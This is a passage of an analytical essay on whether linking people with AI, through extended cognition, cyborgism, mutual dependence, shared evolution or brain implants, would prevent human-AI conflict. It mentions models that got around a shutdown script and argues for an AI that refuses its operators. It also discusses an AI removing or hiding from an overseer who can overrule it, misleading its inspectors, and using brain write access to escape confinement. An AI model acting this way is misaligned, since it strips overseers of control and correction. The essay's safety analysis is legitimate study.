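If Clark and Chalmers are right, people could join their minds with machines without an implant, and speed would matter less than Musk thinks. He expects a faster connection to stop AI from being "other". Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Inga's link to her memory is much faster than Otto's link to his notebook. They reply with a third character, Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. Lucy may think less efficiently, but she still believes what she remembers, as long as she can recall it without much trouble.

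Clark and Chalmers do not think that every tool qualifies. They identify four features that make Otto's case so clear:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

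They are confident that the first three are important but less sure about the fourth, since people may acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them.

Other philosophers accept nearly all of this but reject the conclusion. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a rival view, embedded cognition, which holds that tools can constantly shape a person's thinking and still be part of the surroundings. On this view, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and he learns the address when he looks it up. Clark and Chalmers object that this adds a needless step to explanations of almost everything Otto does. But a longer explanation can still be true, and the extra step describes something that does happen.

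The parity principle cannot settle the dispute, because it can be turned around. Someone convinced that an entry in a notebook is not a belief could argue that anything in the head that works just like the entry is not a belief either. To choose between the two versions, we would already have to know whether minds can extend beyond the head. The remaining argument is that a broader concept of belief is more useful for explaining what people do. This is plausible for Otto, but it makes the boundary of the mind partly a matter of convenience, and where philosophers draw that boundary does not affect how an AI behaves.

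### Whether an AI assistant passes the test

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of their conditions for counting as part of a person's mind, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Today, a baker might use an AI assistant to plan her orders, write to suppliers and arrange shifts.

She may satisfy the first condition only in some areas. If she never orders flour without asking the assistant, it is a constant in that part of her life, but she doesn't consult it about how to knead dough. The second condition is easy to satisfy, because the assistant is on her phone and answers in seconds. But the assistant is less stable than Otto's notebook, because the company that runs it can replace the model overnight.

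The assistant differs most from the notebook on the fourth condition. It may store preferences she once approved, but most of what it tells her is new. She cannot have already accepted a letter or plan that it has just composed. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for such cases, which fall between what a person intends from within and what an outside process contributes. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that an outside device can do some of a person's processing from the more contentious claim that particular beliefs can be outside the brain. The assistant could do some of the baker's planning without its unread suggestions being her beliefs.

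That leaves automatic acceptance. Otto has little reason to doubt a notebook he wrote himself, but the baker has reason to check her assistant, since a fluent answer can be wrong. The position paper *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a confident automated recommendation and check it less, especially under time pressure. So an assistant comes closest to being part of someone's mind when that person has stopped checking it. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) raise a similar concern in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*. Using the idea of extended cognition, they conclude that AI can be expected to replace students' own thinking.

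An assistant that passed every test might be no less likely to turn against its user. Clark and Chalmers do not discuss conflict with AI, but their thesis gives the identity route its best philosophical support, because they conclude that Otto himself is a system made up of a body and a notebook. They add that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. This gives people a reason to protect Otto's notebook, but it does not give an assistant a reason to protect its user. Otto does not face this problem because his notebook has no goals.

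Clark and Chalmers allow that a spouse, a secretary or an accountant could partly hold a person's beliefs, given enough trust and reliance. But an accountant who holds many of a client's beliefs about her money can still steal the money, and her trust makes the theft easier. An AI system may also have goals, so it could be part of someone's extended mind and still have separate interests.

The extended mind thesis also does not guarantee that the person would be at the centre of the joint mind, or in charge of it. According to *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark has held that the human organism, and especially the brain, remains the core and most active part. The article challenges this and raises the possibility of "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine is at the centre and people extend it. Not every machine that uses outside resources would qualify. In *ChatGPT,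 extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot called Digital Andy that answers questions by looking up passages in 58 of Clark's publications, and they concluded that it was not an extended system.

### Cyborgism, or steering a model by hand

Some AI safety researchers have tried to keep the person in charge by changing how people use language models. In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher janus and Nicholas Kees coined the term "cyborgism" for this approach in a LessWrong post. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction from the same year, describes it as a way to use the general intelligence of language models and reports that two training programmes for safety researchers had taken it up.

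A language model trained only to predict text will continue whatever text it receives. Given the first paragraph of a research memo, it writes a plausible second one, and a different one if run again. Someone using the cyborgist approach steers the argument by comparing several continuations, choosing the most promising, editing it, perhaps adding a few lines, and generating more. If the argument goes wrong, she returns to an earlier point and tries another continuation.

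Kees and janus thought this was safer than asking an AI agent to do safety research by itself. An agent that can carry out research has to pursue goals for a long time, and those goals may be the wrong ones. A text predictor can imitate a character with goals, but it does not need any lasting goal of its own to be useful in this way. They also hoped the method would help safety research more than AI research in general, but acknowledged that it might not. Cyborgism is closest to the parity route, since it uses AI to make people more capable, but it also tries to prevent conflict by not creating AI agents that could come into conflict with people.

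However, the model's suggestions also steer the work. If the model offers five continuations, the person chooses among those five and may never think of a sixth. The longer she works this way, the more the work's direction depends on what the model happened to suggest.

Developers have since put much of their effort into agents, which take a goal, plan how to reach it and carry out many steps before anyone looks at the result. This has weakened the case for cyborgism in two ways. Developers train agents to complete tasks, often by rewarding success, and Salib and Goldstein expect this process to produce wrong goals. Steering by hand is also much slower than using an agent, a drawback it shares with Buterin's plan for people to take part in each decision. Someone who took thirty seconds to choose each of a thousand steps would need more than eight hours.

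Kees and janus expected autonomous agents to disempower humanity eventually unless people coordinated to prevent it, and they wanted to make progress on safety first. A researcher can still work with a language model as they proposed, and may think better as a result. But the method cannot protect her from agents that other people build, and time is running out for the safety work it was meant to help.

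### Making each side correct the other

Gutoreva and colleagues think that AI agents call for a different approach to safety. Older research on automation assumed that good design could always restore a person's ability to supervise a machine. They argue that agents break this assumption because they work through long tasks and can disrupt supervision before the person can restore it. AI also changes how people think, including how they think about supervising it. They conclude that external constraints alone cannot make AI safe, and that designers should treat the person and the AI as one cognitive system.

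In the "symbiotic cognition" of such a system, the person sets goals, interprets the context and makes value judgements, while the AI finds patterns, combines information and explores what would happen if things were different. Each also constrains the other, whereas Otto's notebook cannot object to what he writes in it. The AI might point out that a plan contradicts the evidence, and the person might reject a suggestion that ignores something she cares about. To make this possible, designers would have the AI justify its claims, show its sources, say how uncertain it is and prompt the person to check when the stakes are high.

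How could anyone tell whether this was working? Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring the coupling by the mutual information between the person's decisions, $H$, and the AI's, $A$:

$$I(H;A)=\sum_{h,a}p(h,a)\log_2\frac{p(h,a)}{p(h)\,p(a)}.$$

Mutual information measures how much we learn about a person's decisions from knowing the AI's, or the reverse. It is zero if they decide independently. If the two always agree on yes-or-no decisions, and each answer is equally common, it is one bit per decision. But it would also be one bit if the person copied the AI, or if the AI always agreed to flatter the person, so a high score does not show that either corrects the other.

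Their alternative is to measure how far a person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. This would identify someone who only copies, but it would not show whether a person disagrees when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a person accepts its advice in 80. If the 20 answers she rejects are all correct, she has accepted all 20 wrong ones and misjudged 40 cases, even though her acceptance rate matches the AI's accuracy.

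Some of the AI's influence may also be hard to correct because it comes before conscious thought. Gutoreva and colleagues draw on the idea of "System 0", a proposed layer of AI-assisted thinking that filters and arranges information at this stage. A news feed does this when it selects what someone will read. They acknowledge that System 0 has yet to be tested directly, but a person still cannot object to an omission she doesn't know about.

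Critics might also say that people and AI are too different to coordinate, because they do not share intentions or adapt at the same speed. Gutoreva and colleagues reply that coordination does not require equality, since experts and novices work together. But an expert musician and a beginner usually both want the piece to go well. A misaligned AI would not share the person's aim, and its "corrections" could lead the person towards its own goals.

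Gutoreva and colleagues' proposal follows the identity route, but mutual correction only works if the person and the AI remain separate enough to disagree. Such correction also conflicts with the automatic acceptance that makes Otto's notebook part of his mind. It requires an AI that lets a person correct it even when the correction interferes with its goal, and developers who knew how to build one would already have solved much of the original problem. The researchers concede that nobody has directly tested their framework and that claims based mainly on chatbots may not apply to agents, even though agents are their main reason for thinking that supervision is no longer enough.

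## The case for mutual dependence between people and separate AI systems

If people and AI systems needed each other, they would have a reason for peace without becoming a single mind. Both might want to be dominant, as Altman fears, but either would harm itself by defeating the other. Licklider, however, expected his computer to need people less and less, so anyone who proposes mutual dependence has to explain what an AI would need from people and why that need would last.

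### The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto

The Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* in June 2025. Its signatories endorse a one-sentence statement that humanity's best hope is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to flourish together, look after one another's well-being and prevent catastrophes. The first signatories included the neural network theorist Shunichi Amari, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and a manga artist.

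Yamakawa's earlier paper, *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, outlines a field of research based on the assumption that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes. The field's aim is to improve people's chances of surviving and living well. Yamakawa accepts that the assumption may be wrong, because superintelligence may be more than a century away, people may decide not to build it, or someone may find a way to control it. The Manifesto goes further and presents symbiosis as the most promising route rather than a fallback. In *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, a series of discussions for people who hesitate to sign the Manifesto, Yamakawa adds that humans should accept AI as a partner and stop thinking in terms of master and servant.

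The Manifesto lists five kinds of activity:

1. Encourage the most advanced AIs to develop ethical principles that respect the well-being of all kinds of intelligence.
2. Build and keep up good relations with those AIs.
3. Use them as an "immune system" that keeps society safe.
4. Help people adapt as ethics and values change.
5. In the short term, suppress conflicts among people that would harm the AIs.

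Only the fifth clearly offers the AIs something they might need, because a war could destroy their data centres. The others mostly rely on the AIs' goodwill or on people's willingness to adjust. Supporters have begun to work out some details. Participants at a July 2025 meeting discussed the immune system, according to *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, and Yamakawa and Endo (2025), in *Emergent Machine Ethics*, study ethical norms that different intelligences would form for themselves. In January 2026 the AI Alignment Network announced a chapter for this work, chaired by Yamakawa, but had not yet settled the chapter's mission.

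One reader of the Manifesto on an online forum objected that people could coexist as equals with a superintelligence only if they had already solved alignment or control, because otherwise the AI would eventually do something they considered catastrophic. Another reader replied that the Manifesto implies spending more on alignment and control, and that coexistence need not be equal. According to this reader, Yamakawa acknowledges that people could offer little of value to an all-powerful superintelligence. The Manifesto would matter most if the AI turned out to be only partly aligned, or if control failed and people still wanted to save what they could.

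The reply makes the Manifesto more plausible but weakens its connection to dependence. The announcement calls for "equal coexistence with AI", which the reply gives up. If people have little to offer, the AI will leave them in peace mainly because it cares about them somewhat, which is a form of alignment. But the AI might need to care only a little if it had to give up almost nothing to keep people safe.

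### An AI that obeys no one in particular

Yamakawa worries about AI that people cannot control, but the philosopher Simon Friederich (2023) also sees a danger in controllable AI. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, he calls a system "intent-aligned" if it always tries to do what its operators want. If such a system were far more intelligent than any human, it would give its operators enormous power, which he thinks someone would almost certainly abuse in time. The result could be human extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

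His argument depends on how long each risk lasts. The risk from misaligned AI could fall to almost nothing once developers learned to align their systems, but the risk from obedient AI would remain for as long as the systems existed, since any new operator might abuse them. If the chance of a disastrous abuse were, for example, 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent.

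A democracy could try to manage this by letting only elected leaders use the most powerful systems, under strict rules. But if a leader broke the rules, an obedient AI would help, and other people would have to stop a leader who controlled the AI. Friederich compares such an AI to an army that puts its commander's wishes before the law.

He therefore wants liberal democracies to develop advanced AI as an "intergenerational social project" that respects human rights and serves people's welfare but refuses to become anyone's instrument. He models this on existing institutions such as universities, where norms like organised scepticism make it harder for powerful people to make research serve their purposes. An AI that could resist a takeover would need some goals of its own, and it might develop others by accident, such as a taste for certain kinds of art or a preference about how markets should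 work. The arrangement would be a symbiosis because people would freely accommodate these goals in return for the AI's help.

The plan still requires developers to solve most of the hard parts of alignment. An AI that respects rights and refuses to help dictators has to acquire those goals in training and keep them. If developers cannot be sure that a system has learned to finish a boat race, they also cannot be sure that it has learned to recognise a dictator. Friederich includes avoiding catastrophic misalignment in his list of steps, but he rejects obedience as the target. He suspects that developers may miss that target anyway and produce systems with odd goals that people then have to live with.

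If an AI can refuse to obey, its mistakes are also harder to correct. Suppose a newly elected government finds that the AI has been neglecting research on rare diseases and orders engineers to change it. The AI would have to decide whether this was a democratic decision or an attempted takeover, and if it decided wrongly, nobody could overrule it. Friederich compares its role to that of a constitutional court. But legislators can amend the constitution, and a court relies on other people to carry out its rulings. A superintelligent AI might not need anyone's help to enforce its decisions.

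The exchange in this symbiosis is also lopsided. People would get medicine, science and protection from tyranny, while the AI would get concessions on matters of taste, which it might be able to obtain for itself. It would keep the peace because of how people had designed it, not because it needed them. Friederich's warning about obedient AI is more convincing than his remedy. Soon after writing the article, he came to think that AI development might have to slow down radically.

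### When partners stop competing

If design cannot guarantee peace between people and AI systems, a shared fate might. In many biological partnerships, separate organisms have largely stopped competing, and in the closest ones the partners reproduce together. A liver cell, for example, has no lasting descendants of its own. Its genes survive only if the whole body has children, so it gains nothing in the long run by crowding out its neighbours. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes how this happens when units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new individual. It also describes parts that break away, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, which began as one animal's own cells and now spread from animal to animal, evolving at their hosts' expense.

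Partners that reproduce separately need other restraints. When wasps lay eggs in a fig without bringing pollen, many fig trees drop the fig and the larvae inside die, so wasps that cheat leave fewer offspring. Organisms can also choose their partners. Some plants send more sugar to the root fungi that supply them with more phosphorus. Rainey expects people would need similar punishments and choices to stay on good terms with AI systems that reproduced and evolved independently.

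Partners can also lose their independence over a long partnership. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* notes that organisms that must rely on others for an essential function typically lose the ability to live without them. Such dependence gives each partner a strong reason not to destroy the other, but it also prevents a badly treated partner from leaving.

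Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, show how far mutual dependence can go. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that formed a partnership with another microbe. Mitochondria have since lost most of their ancestors' genes and can no longer live outside the cell. When the cell divides, both new cells inherit mitochondria, so a mitochondrion that killed its cell would usually end its own line too. Some conflict remains where the two don't always reproduce together. Most plants pass on mitochondria through their seeds but not their pollen, and in some species the mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen.

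People and today's AI systems are far from mutually dependent. Solé and colleagues point out that engineers can copy, pause or restart an artificial system without loss to it, whereas an organism's survival depends on what it does. If a chatbot gave someone fatal advice, the same model would keep running for everyone else. People can punish a bad AI system by switching to a competitor, and its developer can retrain it, but a system that resists shutdown would probably resist these measures too.

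### Whether people and AI could become one individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) suggests that people and AI could come to share a fate if children inherited the partnership. In Rainey's example, each child receives a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. A family whose AI was good at keeping children healthy would tend to have more descendants, and its AI would tend to be copied more often. Natural selection would then act on the pair. An AI that harmed its person would be less likely to have successors, much like a mitochondrion that harmed its cell.

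His 2026 article distinguishes this from two other possibilities. In one, AI systems reproduce by themselves and then form partnerships with people. In the other, which resembles the present, developers keep updating large systems that do not reproduce but do influence how people live. Such systems can change human evolution, but they do not give people and AI a common line of descent. Rainey also considers a company that stores its routines and training methods in an AI. The company could copy the AI to a new site and recruit people to work with it. Competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves best, and the companies would probably keep the employees who followed the AI's directions.

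Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg explored the general idea in a 2025 article in *PNAS*. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of it in people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on whom people meet and what jobs they get. They imagine a future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that they suggest people might become components of an entity that AI coordinates. Hochberg does not find this necessarily threatening, because the parts lost their autonomy in many earlier evolutionary transitions that still produced more complex and stable forms of life.

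A partnership that is stable as a whole may still be bad for one of its members. In the partnership that produced complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondria. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondria's position, "essential but subordinate", and that having created AI would not protect them. Evolution would favour whichever partner was better placed to coordinate the whole. People might be safe from attack in such an arrangement, but they would lose much of what they wanted to protect.

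Evolution would also be slow. Human generations last about 25 to 30 years, so four rounds of selection on inherited pairs would take roughly a century. Developers now replace their models within months. Laws could fairly soon require children to inherit an AI, as Rainey suggests, but natural selection could not align the partners' interests in time to prevent a conflict in the next few decades.

Dependence does not by itself create a new individual. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* observes that people in modern societies depend on each other more than ever, but that this does not make a society reproduce as a unit. Even if people and AI did become one individual in this evolutionary sense, they could still disagree because, as Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, they would need further organisation to think as one.

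Solé and colleagues also expect tight integration to be risky. They call it "the most scalable and the most fragile" form of human-AI coupling. A person who uses simple tools has to supervise each one, so their attention limits how many they can use. The partners in a tightly coupled pair exchange information quickly, which lets them correct problems early and take on more. But errors spread just as quickly if the person stops checking. The researchers think a stable new individual would need a way to align the partners' incentives and suppress conflict between them. They reach these conclusions by comparing kinds of system on a conceptual map, without measuring how often integrated pairs succeed or fail.

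AI systems that reproduced by themselves would have the strongest interests of their own, and some biologists think people should never allow them to exist. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* describes a 2026 article in which Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue that evolution tends to produce selfish actors. If people control the reproduction of such systems imperfectly, the ones that escape control will leave the most copies, just as antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them. Animal breeders avoided this problem by choosing docile animals, but AI developers select for intelligence, which makes escape easier. The three researchers want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, which would rule out a partnership between independent lineages.

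The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that today's AI is fully domesticated. A model that deceives someone does not leave more copies of itself, so he thinks it has no selfish interest in deceiving anyone. He agrees that people should not release self-replicating agents into the wild, and he and Friederich gave a similar warning about AI "going feral" in *The Selfish Machine*. If Boudry is right, there is less conflict to prevent, but mutual dependence would also give an AI less reason to cooperate, because an AI with no interests has nothing to lose. However, a system can have reasons to resist people without having evolved selfish interests, as with the models that got around a shutdown script to finish the maths problems they had been assigned.

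### When repeated cooperation pays

Partners without shared descendants can still have a reason to cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Salib and Goldstein want the law to make such dealings possible. They argue that a bare right not to be switched off would not bring peace, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more capable, and because any gain for one side would be a loss for the other. A contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other would also fail, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But courts could enforce smaller bargains, such as a cancer cure in return for computing power. AI systems would need to be able to own property, so that they could keep what they earned, and to sue people who wronged them, as corporations already can. Once they owned property, the law could also deter them with fines. Salib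 and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell even to AI that does everything better, because its time may be too valuable to spend on lesser work. They acknowledge that these rights are "not a panacea".

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what this kind of peace depends on. In each round, a person and an AI can each keep a bargain or cheat. If both keep it, each gets a reward of $R = 3$. If both cheat, each gets $P = 1$. If only one cheats, the cheat gets $T = 5$ and the other gets nothing. In a single round, cheating always pays better. But suppose that each side cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the AI gives to the next round compared with this one. If it always cooperates, its total payoff is

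$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

If it cheats now, it gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round, which comes to $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With these numbers, the AI has to give the next round at least half the weight of the present one, because $(5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$.

Now suppose the AI learns to run its own power stations and repair its own hardware, so that its payoff without cooperation rises from 1 to 2.5. The threshold becomes $2/2.5 = 0.8$. If the payoff rises to 3, the threshold is 1, and cooperation fails for any AI that values the future even slightly less than the present. Above 3, the AI is better off without people no matter how patient it is. The person still needs the partnership as much as before. Cooperation therefore requires dependence to stay mutual, but progress in AI tends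 to make it one-sided.

The weight an AI puts on the future also depends on whether it expects to remain in use. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its owner will replace it before the next round, $\delta$ can be at most 0.75. That is enough for cooperation when the AI gets 1 by itself, but not when it gets 2.5. A company that often replaces its models may therefore give them less reason to keep their bargains, unless they expect their successors to pursue the same goals.

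The model leaves out several things that make peace harder. Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because if each side expects the other to cheat, both will. In the model, the person also notices cheating at once. If the AI could cheat for ten rounds before the person noticed, it would have reason to cooperate only if $\delta^{10} \ge 0.5$, which raises the threshold for $\delta$ from 0.5 to about 0.93. If both sides knew that the AI would stop needing people after twenty rounds, the AI would have no reason to cooperate in the twentieth. The person would expect this and have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning would apply to the nineteenth round and all the earlier ones.

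The most serious omission is an attack that kills people or permanently disempowers them. The threat of losing future trade works only if people survive and remain free to withhold it. An AI capable of such an attack would compare the value of continued trade with what it could gain by taking everything people had.

The model also assumes that the AI cares only about its own payoff. Suppose instead that it values the person's payoff a quarter as much as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3.75 to it, while cheating a cooperative person is still worth 5. If the AI gets 3 without cooperation and the person gets 1, that outcome is worth 3.25 to the AI. The threshold is now $(5-3.75)/(5-3.25)$, or about 0.71, so cooperation is possible again at the point where it had failed. This supports the reply to the Manifesto's critic, since a partly aligned AI might keep a bargain that an indifferent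 one would break. But developers would still have to make the AI care about people, because trade would not do that.

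## The case that joining does not remove the conflict

Many people who work on AI safety doubt that joining people to machines would prevent a conflict between the two. Most of their arguments are about brain-computer interfaces, though some also apply to software tools. Almost none of the arguments hold if the AI is already well aligned.

### What an implant would add

Nick Bostrom made an influential case against brain-computer interfaces in chapter 2 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether they could make a person superintelligent, which, as niplav points out, is a different question from whether the result would be safe. But the parity route requires people to keep up with AI, so it matters whether implants would help them. *SRG 4*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, summarises his reasons for doubt: brain surgery carries serious health risks, the eyes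 and ears are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

The last of these is the most serious. A student who received a physics textbook straight into her cortex would still have to understand it, which takes much longer than reading the words. To speed up understanding, engineers would have to upgrade almost the whole brain. Bostrom observes that a device able to do a whole brain's work would be a human-level AI, and that it would run just as well outside the skull.

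Bostrom also doubts that people could download thoughts from one another. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, depending on its experiences, so there is no common format. People get around this by putting their thoughts into language. A device that translated directly between two brains would have to interpret the activity in each, and he thinks building it would probably be as hard as building human-level AI.

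The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment on rats that Bostrom himself describes. Researchers connected a chip to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and trained the chip to recognise the patterns for "left lever" and "right lever". The chip then sent on an especially clear version of the correct pattern, which made the rats better than normal at the memory task. So an implant can improve a healthy memory, at least when there are only two things to remember. Bostrom asks whether the method would work for many more memories, and whether it would help anyone who could use pen and paper.

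Bostrom's objections weaken the parity route, because an implant that adds little will not keep anyone on par with AI. They weaken the information route less. He compares an implant that picks up inner speech to a microphone with speech recognition, but a microphone misses the reactions people never put into words, which alignment aid is meant to record. The objections do not affect mutual dependence, which does not need implants. If the AI were well aligned, a disappointing implant would waste money and pose a medical risk, but it would not leave anyone vulnerable to the AI.

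### A faster link and a stronger AI

Suppose implants work and make people twice as good at supervising AI. niplav argues that this advantage disappears as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable. An implant multiplies human ability by a constant factor, while AI keeps improving.

A simple model shows how much time the factor buys. If an implant makes people $k$ times better and AI's capability doubles every $T$ years, AI cancels the gain after

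$$t = T\log_2 k$$

years. If AI doubles in capability every six months, a twofold gain lasts six months. Even a thousandfold gain would last only about five years, because ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024.

niplav also doubts that a faster link would change what people can do. Someone with a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers, study its behaviour and inspect its internal workings. If none of this makes the AI safe, doing it faster will not make it much safer.

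One reply is that a temporary advantage could be valuable if it came at the right moment. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the available enhancements would let people keep up with AI for a few weeks or months at most, as he writes in a forum comment, *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023). But people who were a little wiser in that period might make better early decisions, above all about how to align the first very powerful systems, and the benefits could last.

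Shulman also mentions lie detection, which a keyboard can't do. If an interface could reliably detect lies, the leaders of the United States and China could each check whether the other was telling the truth about an AI treaty. This would reduce a conflict between people that might otherwise push both countries to rush to build dangerous systems. Nobody has the necessary mind-reading technology yet, and using it would not involve merging with an AI.

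The constant-factor argument shows that parity cannot last. It also counts against the identity route whenever "merging" means only a faster exchange between two separate parties. It does not rule out dependence, because an AI can still need a slow partner. Nor does it rule out the information route, since better data during training might change which goals an AI acquires, and people would not have to match its speed afterwards. A well-aligned AI would not be competing with people. Shulman expects such an AI to understand very well what people mean in ordinary speech, and he thinks human thought is a tighter bottleneck than communication.

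### Whether merging presupposes alignment

The strongest objection to merging is that it seems circular. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), uses the instrumental convergence argument to show why people could not simply switch off a superintelligent machine. niplav applies the same reasoning to a person who is connected to an AI and can interfere with its actions or goals.

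Imagine that an AI runs a shipping company's fleet, and that a dispatcher with an implant can overrule it. If the AI's goals differ from hers, it does worse by its own standard every time she steps in. It therefore has a reason to remove her, or to make the important decisions somewhere she cannot see. If it shares her goals, she is safe, but she would be just as safe with a keyboard. In an earlier comment, quoted in the discussion of niplav's post, Shulman concluded that creating aligned AI through an interface "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with", and so the interface is superfluous. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.)

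The argument is less decisive than it looks, because AI systems may not fall neatly into these two groups. niplav assumes an AI that maximises a single measure of success, and accepts that merging might help with an AI that does not. Thorstad's point about systems with many goals applies here too. An AI that cared somewhat about its dispatcher, or about following instructions, might tolerate being overruled, and her corrections could then catch its smaller mistakes. Developers could also connect people to an AI while it was still too weak to get rid of them, and use their reactions to train it. That might work, but the AI's safety would then come from the training, so this proposal belongs to the information route.

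Others would avoid this circularity by doing without a separate AI. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using implants, genetic engineering or brain emulation (uploading) to increase the intelligence of minds that work like human brains. It argues that if such minds arrived before AGI, people would avoid the alignment problem entirely. A commenter on niplav's post similarly suggests wiring human brains together and using narrow AI systems only to translate between them. If those systems had no aims of their own, they would have no reason to remove anyone.

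Bostrom's doubts about translation apply to the commenter's idea, because the translator might have to be a human-level AI. Greatly enhanced people could also be dangerous, and niplav worries that they might be unable to cope with what they discovered or become "drunk with power". People already have conflicting aims, and making some people far more intelligent would not reconcile those aims.

Merging with an AI that has its own goals is safe only if the AI is already well aligned, and in that case people don't need to merge with it to be safe. This circularity defeats the identity argument, which says that merging removes the conflict by making the person and the AI one. It also defeats versions of the parity argument that rely on a person's veto. Mutual dependence avoids this problem for as long as the AI really needs people, because an AI has no reason to remove someone whose contribution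 it cannot replace.

### The cortex and the limbic system

Musk's comparison with the limbic system does not answer this objection, even though a person's reasoning and urges often conflict without one removing the other. As niplav objected, the limbic system is not the cleverer of the two. In Musk's picture the AI is cleverer than the person, which puts the person in the position of the limbic system. The AI could then override the person without their consent, as a man on a diet can hide the biscuits or take a drug that suppresses his appetite.

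Someone defending Musk could reply that people spend much of their lives using their intelligence to satisfy urges for good food, love and comfort, which shows that a more intelligent layer can serve a simpler one. This is true, but the cortex and the limbic system grew from the same genes and depend on the same body, and neither can live without the other. An AI layer could run in a data centre and continue after its user died. For the comparison to hold, engineers would have to give the AI a similar stake in the person's survival, or make it care about the person directly.

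This objection applies only to Musk's version of the identity route. If the AI layer were well aligned, it might behave much as he hopes.

### The danger of letting an AI write to the brain

A closer connection could also make a hostile AI more dangerous. Safety researchers often hope to confine an untrusted system to computers, with only indirect access to the outside world. An implant that writes to the brain would give the system a direct way to influence a person, who could then act on its behalf. Shulman thinks it is a bad idea to give an untrusted advanced AI both read and write access to human brains.

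An AI can already influence people with words, but niplav argues that people have some protection against this because their ancestors spent so much time around others who tried to manipulate them. Signals sent straight to neurons would bypass that protection, and the brain has not evolved to resist them. Engineers could allow the AI to send only a little information to a small region of the brain, but this would make the connection less useful. It also might not protect people enough, because the parts of the brain are not cleanly separated. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience and cites no experiment on this, so the size of the danger is uncertain.

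The obvious remedy is an implant that only reads brain activity. It would still help an AI learn about human psychology, but the AI could not use it to change what happens in the person's brain. Some risk would remain, because an AI that knew how its supervisors inspected it might arrange its inner workings so that their tools showed something misleading or upsetting. This could also happen with an ordinary screen.

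Write access is therefore a problem mainly for the identity route, which requires signals to flow both ways. Alignment aid doesn't require it, and neither does some of the parity route, because Musk complains most about how slowly people get information out. Trade between people and separate AI systems is unaffected. A well-aligned AI would not abuse its access, but someone else might. Russell told Zagórna in a 2020 interview that people might find ways to break into connected brains and control them.

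### How much of the hybrid would be human

Even if an AI never turned on the person it had merged with, the result might contain very little of the person. Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* collects several versions of this worry. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thinks merging is pointless because computers could have far more processing power than a brain, which would make the hybrid almost indistinguishable from a pure AI. Kurzweil supports connecting brains to computers, but even he has said that this would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

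The survey's estimates of the brain's capacity range from $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. If the machine part of a hybrid performed $10^{20}$ operations per second, the brain would do at most a thousandth of the processing, and perhaps only a millionth.

Even if the brain did only a small share of the processing, it could still direct the machine, just as a captain decides where a much heavier ship goes. But this would work only if the machine did what the brain wanted, which is the alignment problem again.

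Sotala and Yampolskiy think the outcome depends on how engineers extend the brain. If engineers gradually added artificial parts that worked like the brain's own, the person might keep roughly the same values. If they attached very different programs, the hybrid might acquire what the engineer Kevin Warwick calls "cyborg values". Competition could favour the less human designs. Bostrom has speculated that people might hand over one skill after another to modules that feel nothing, until they no longer experienced anything themselves, and that such people could outcompete everyone else.

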